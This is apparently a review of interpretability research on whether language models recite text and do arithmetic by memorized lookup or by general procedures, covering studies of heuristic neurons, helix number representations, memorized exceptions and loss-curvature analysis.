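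In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the answer. One group promotes any form of "sell". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them. Some direct links from words in the licence to the "sell" group may be memorized. On this account, the model uses its general grammar and stores only a correction.

The researchers tested the present-tense features on 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and on 20 controls. The features were active at the expected positions in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. Steering them at a strength of −0.7 made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell". Steering also changed the verb forms in a made-up licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the cross-layer graph.

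The present-tense features are general, since an entry for the MIT licence wouldn't be active on 11 unrelated lists. The nine misses suggest that "lists of present-tense verbs" doesn't quite describe them. But the steering result doesn't show how much the model relies on these features when it recites the licence. The steered features are in layers 22 and 25 of a 26-layer model, so close to the output that a push away from present-tense verbs might change the word however the model had arrived at it.

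The researchers accept that either reading could be right. One reader was unconvinced by the case and thought it might show only that the cross-layer transcoder had missed one feature.

A more direct test, without either transcoder, would be to find the neurons in Gemma that carry the present-tense signal and disable them while the model recites the licence. "Sell" should lose probability to forms such as "selling" if the model relies partly on grammar, and should stay likely if lookup is enough. Changing the wording of the licence would be less informative, because the model might use grammar only after lookup has failed.

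### Three accounts of addition

Arithmetic is harder to classify because a model could add by rule or recall many memorized sums. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides most earlier research on how language models do arithmetic into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) is the main work supporting the heuristic view. The researchers studied four language models, mainly Llama 3 8B, on problems such as 226 − 68. About 200 neurons in each of the last 16 layers were enough to get the answers right, and the researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple rules. For example, one neuron is active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to an even first number or to a result with a particular remainder.

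Several rules together can give an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one rule promotes results from 150 to 180, another promotes results that end in 8, and a third promotes results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and only 158 also satisfies the third.

Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they disabled all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%. The other heuristics could often still produce the right answer. Problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons on average than those it got right, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. They place the mechanism somewhere between a robust algorithm and memorization.

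Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, give an algorithmic account. They studied three models on sums of numbers from 0 to 99 and found that each number $a$ lies on a generalized helix, described by nine values:

$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

For example, the values for $T = 10$ depend only on the last digit. When the researchers replaced a number's activations with a version computed from these nine values, the model could still use the number nearly as well. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order did not preserve this ability, so the nine values aren't flexible enough to fit just any pattern.

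They then traced the addition through GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Attention heads copy both helices to the last position in the prompt. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. Replacing the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helices kept about 75% of their performance.

Kantamneni and Tegmark think the model combines the two numbers with the Clock algorithm, but they couldn't isolate the multiplication the algorithm requires. The helix for the sum also had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models. They suggest the Clock could be one of several methods working together.

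In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than moving six steps around a circle of twelve months. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP neurons.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the same mechanism in transcoders. They found features that copied these neurons and disabled those features instead.

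| What the researchers disabled in layer 18 | Addition accuracy before | Addition accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| The 28 neurons | 95% | 24% |
| All the other MLP neurons | 95% | 86% |
| Transcoder features that copy the 28 neurons | 94.3% | 30.6% |

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) uses a gradient-based method that needs less compute. Its 40 highest-ranked neurons for addition included 17 of the 28 neurons. The method also found 14 of the 15 neurons that Feucht and colleagues had identified for questions about weekdays.

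The strongest evidence for a reusable step comes from swaps between tasks. When Feucht and colleagues copied the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Swaps of this kind succeeded about as often as the model answers month questions correctly by itself. Swaps in the other direction, from month questions into addition problems, produced the expected sum in over 60% of cases and never produced a month. (Some of these answers were too high by exactly 100, which the researchers can't fully explain.)

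The swaps worked even for month questions that the model got wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October. In 63% of the swaps from such questions, the copied value gave the right sum (30 in this example). In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month. A memorized list of month questions would have no sum to copy, so the swaps rule it out for these questions.

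### Where the accounts of addition disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from describing the same neurons at different levels. One of the 28 neurons responds to odd sums and another to even sums. Nikankin and colleagues would call each of them a heuristic, while Feucht and colleagues describe them as a group with period 2. When Feucht's team disabled both neurons, probability shifted from the correct answer to neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity, as expected under either description.

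The studies also covered different problems, with Nikankin and colleagues including four operations and larger numbers. About 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it. They regard periodic features as only part of the mechanism, because the heuristics they identified also include ranges and digit patterns. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) adds that heuristic and exact computations can coexist in one model.

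The accounts disagree about how the model combines the two numbers. On calendar questions, about 17 of Feucht's 28 neurons multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other. In one of these neurons, the first signal is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the second is strong when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. This resembles one entry in a table of remainders. The full table would have 25 entries, compared with 10,000 for a table of every sum of two numbers from 1 to 100.

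However, a neuron that multiplies two cosines could have the same peaks as one that acts as a table entry. Researchers might tell them apart by moving a number's representation gradually around its circle. The neuron's activation should change smoothly if it multiplies cosines and switch on and off more abruptly if it acts as a table entry.

A periodic pattern by itself is weak evidence for an algorithm. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found strong periodic patterns in the number representations of LSTMs, an older type of language model, but simple probes couldn't read the corresponding remainders from those representations. The swaps and ablations in Llama are better evidence because they show that the model uses the pattern.

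Even the heuristic account differs greatly from a list of memorized problems. There are about 500,000 subtractions with whole numbers up to 1,000 and no negative results, but Nikankin's team needed only about 3,200 neurons to explain how Llama answers them. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) also found a shared set of neurons for the same calculations in symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions.

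The percentage makes the repair look more impressive than it is. The copied activations came from the same calculation, in layers where the answer was already readable, so copying them may have just copied the answer. The result shows that the formats share a late stage of processing, but the model might still reach that stage in different ways.

### Memorized mistakes in a network that can add

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions. They replaced 5% of the answers with wrong ones, which the network could learn only by memorizing them. One training example gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. The network learned all the wrong answers and still added new numbers almost perfectly.

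The network contained traces of the correct sums for the altered problems, which it should not have if it looked up the wrong answers and skipped the addition. Partway through training, it answered even these problems correctly, though it had never seen their correct answers, and it learned the wrong ones only later. When the researchers tried to read the first digit of the answer one layer before the end of the finished network, they got the correct digit on about 50% of the altered problems and the memorized one on about 10%. After the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

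A second task tested whether memorized answers depend on the ordinary calculation. The network learned that Adam's mentor is Drew and that Drew has a crush on Helen, then had to answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" For some such questions, the training data gave a random wrong name. When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor, the network became less likely to give the memorized name, though the effect was smaller than on questions with correct answers. A lookup table could go straight from the question to the memorized name without identifying the mentor.

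The memories also seem to depend on many parts of the input at once. In the addition network, disabling the attention heads for the first digits harmed ordinary answers much more than memorized ones, and disabling the heads for the second digits did the opposite. This makes sense because the first digit of a sum depends mainly on the first digits of the two numbers, but recognizing a particular problem requires the other digits too.

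The network memorizes an exception by changing how individual neurons respond to that input. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On 3536 + 4028, its activation was 2.07 before the network memorized the wrong answer and 0.18 afterwards, while its overall pattern stayed much the same. Du and colleagues call this an "outlier heuristic". When they restored the pre-memorization activations in the higher layers, the network largely lost its memorized answers but could still add new numbers.

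The best explanation of this network is therefore an addition procedure with about 2,000 exceptions built on top of it. A test on new problems would miss every exception, because the exceptions affect only training examples. An ablation could also mislead, because damaging the general procedure harms the memorized answers too, and someone might wrongly conclude that the network calculates them.

These were small networks trained from scratch, and a larger share of wrong answers would eventually have destroyed the rule. The result also may not extend to facts such as which sport an athlete plays, because the network has no reliable rule there to build exceptions on.

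### Weights that matter on only a few inputs

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for memorization in the weights of a whole model. It measured *loss curvature*, or how sharply the model's error rises when its weights move in a particular direction. Recalling a memorized passage tends to depend sharply on a few directions, which differ from passage to passage.

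Averaging over many texts therefore makes the memorizing directions look flat. A direction with a curvature of 100 on one text in a thousand and 0 on the rest averages 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 on every text averages 1.

To make the calculation practical, Merullo and colleagues split each weight matrix into simple pieces that connect an input direction $j$ to an output direction $i$. They estimate the curvature of a piece as

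$$\lambda_i\, \mu_j,$$

where $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the layer's inputs use direction $j$, and $\lambda_i$ measures how sensitive the loss is to direction $i$.

They applied this to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. At one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized passages than to other text, while the most curved 10% responded 26% more strongly to other text. Removing the flat directions greatly reduced recitation, even of passages the researchers hadn't targeted.

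The same edit made the model worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but largely spared its logical reasoning and its ability to answer questions whose answers were in the prompt. Merullo and colleagues place these abilities on a continuum from recitation to reasoning. They suggest that arithmetic and factual recall rely on specialized directions whether or not the model has memorized the answer.

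A flat direction could therefore be part of a general procedure rather than a stored answer. Ordinary text contains few sums, so an addition procedure would have a small $\mu_j$ and look flat even if it worked for every pair of numbers. Feucht's 28 neurons could be an example. Researchers could check by measuring the curvature again using only addition problems. A reusable step would matter on nearly all of them and so have high average curvature, while the weights for individually stored sums would still look flat.

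### When the difference is a matter of degree

A network that learns random labels has to be a lookup table, because every answer needs its own entry. On most other tasks, a network can store pieces that each cover some of the inputs. How close it is to a lookup table then depends on how fast the number of pieces grows as the task gets larger.

The addition method taught in school contains a lookup table. Children memorize the 100 sums of two single digits and learn a rule for carrying. The table stays the same size however long the numbers are, so the method as a whole is an algorithm. Range heuristics do grow with the size of the numbers, but more slowly than a list of all possible sums. If each neuron covers about 30 results, doubling the largest number roughly doubles the number of range neurons needed, while the list quadruples in length.

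We can count exceptions to a rule in a similar way. Suppose a language has 1,000 nouns and ten possible plural endings. Listing an ending for every noun takes 3.3 bits per noun, or about 3,320 bits in all. With a general rule, each exception takes about 10 bits to identify the noun and 3.3 bits to give its ending.

| Exceptions to the rule | Bits for the exceptions | Bits for a full list |
|---|---|---|
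| 50 | 664 | 3,322 |
| 250 | 3,322 | 3,322 |
| 500 | 6,644 | 3,322 |

If we ignore the few bits needed to state the rule, the rule saves space only if fewer than a quarter of the nouns are exceptions. A different code would change that threshold, and the network may not use the shorter description. Du's network still computed the correct sum on problems where it had to give a different answer.

In such mixed cases, saying which inputs the rule covers is more useful than calling the whole network a lookup table or an algorithm. Readers can predict the model's answer to a new sum from "The model adds correctly except on these 2,000 problems," but not from "The model is 95% algorithmic," which doesn't identify the exceptions.
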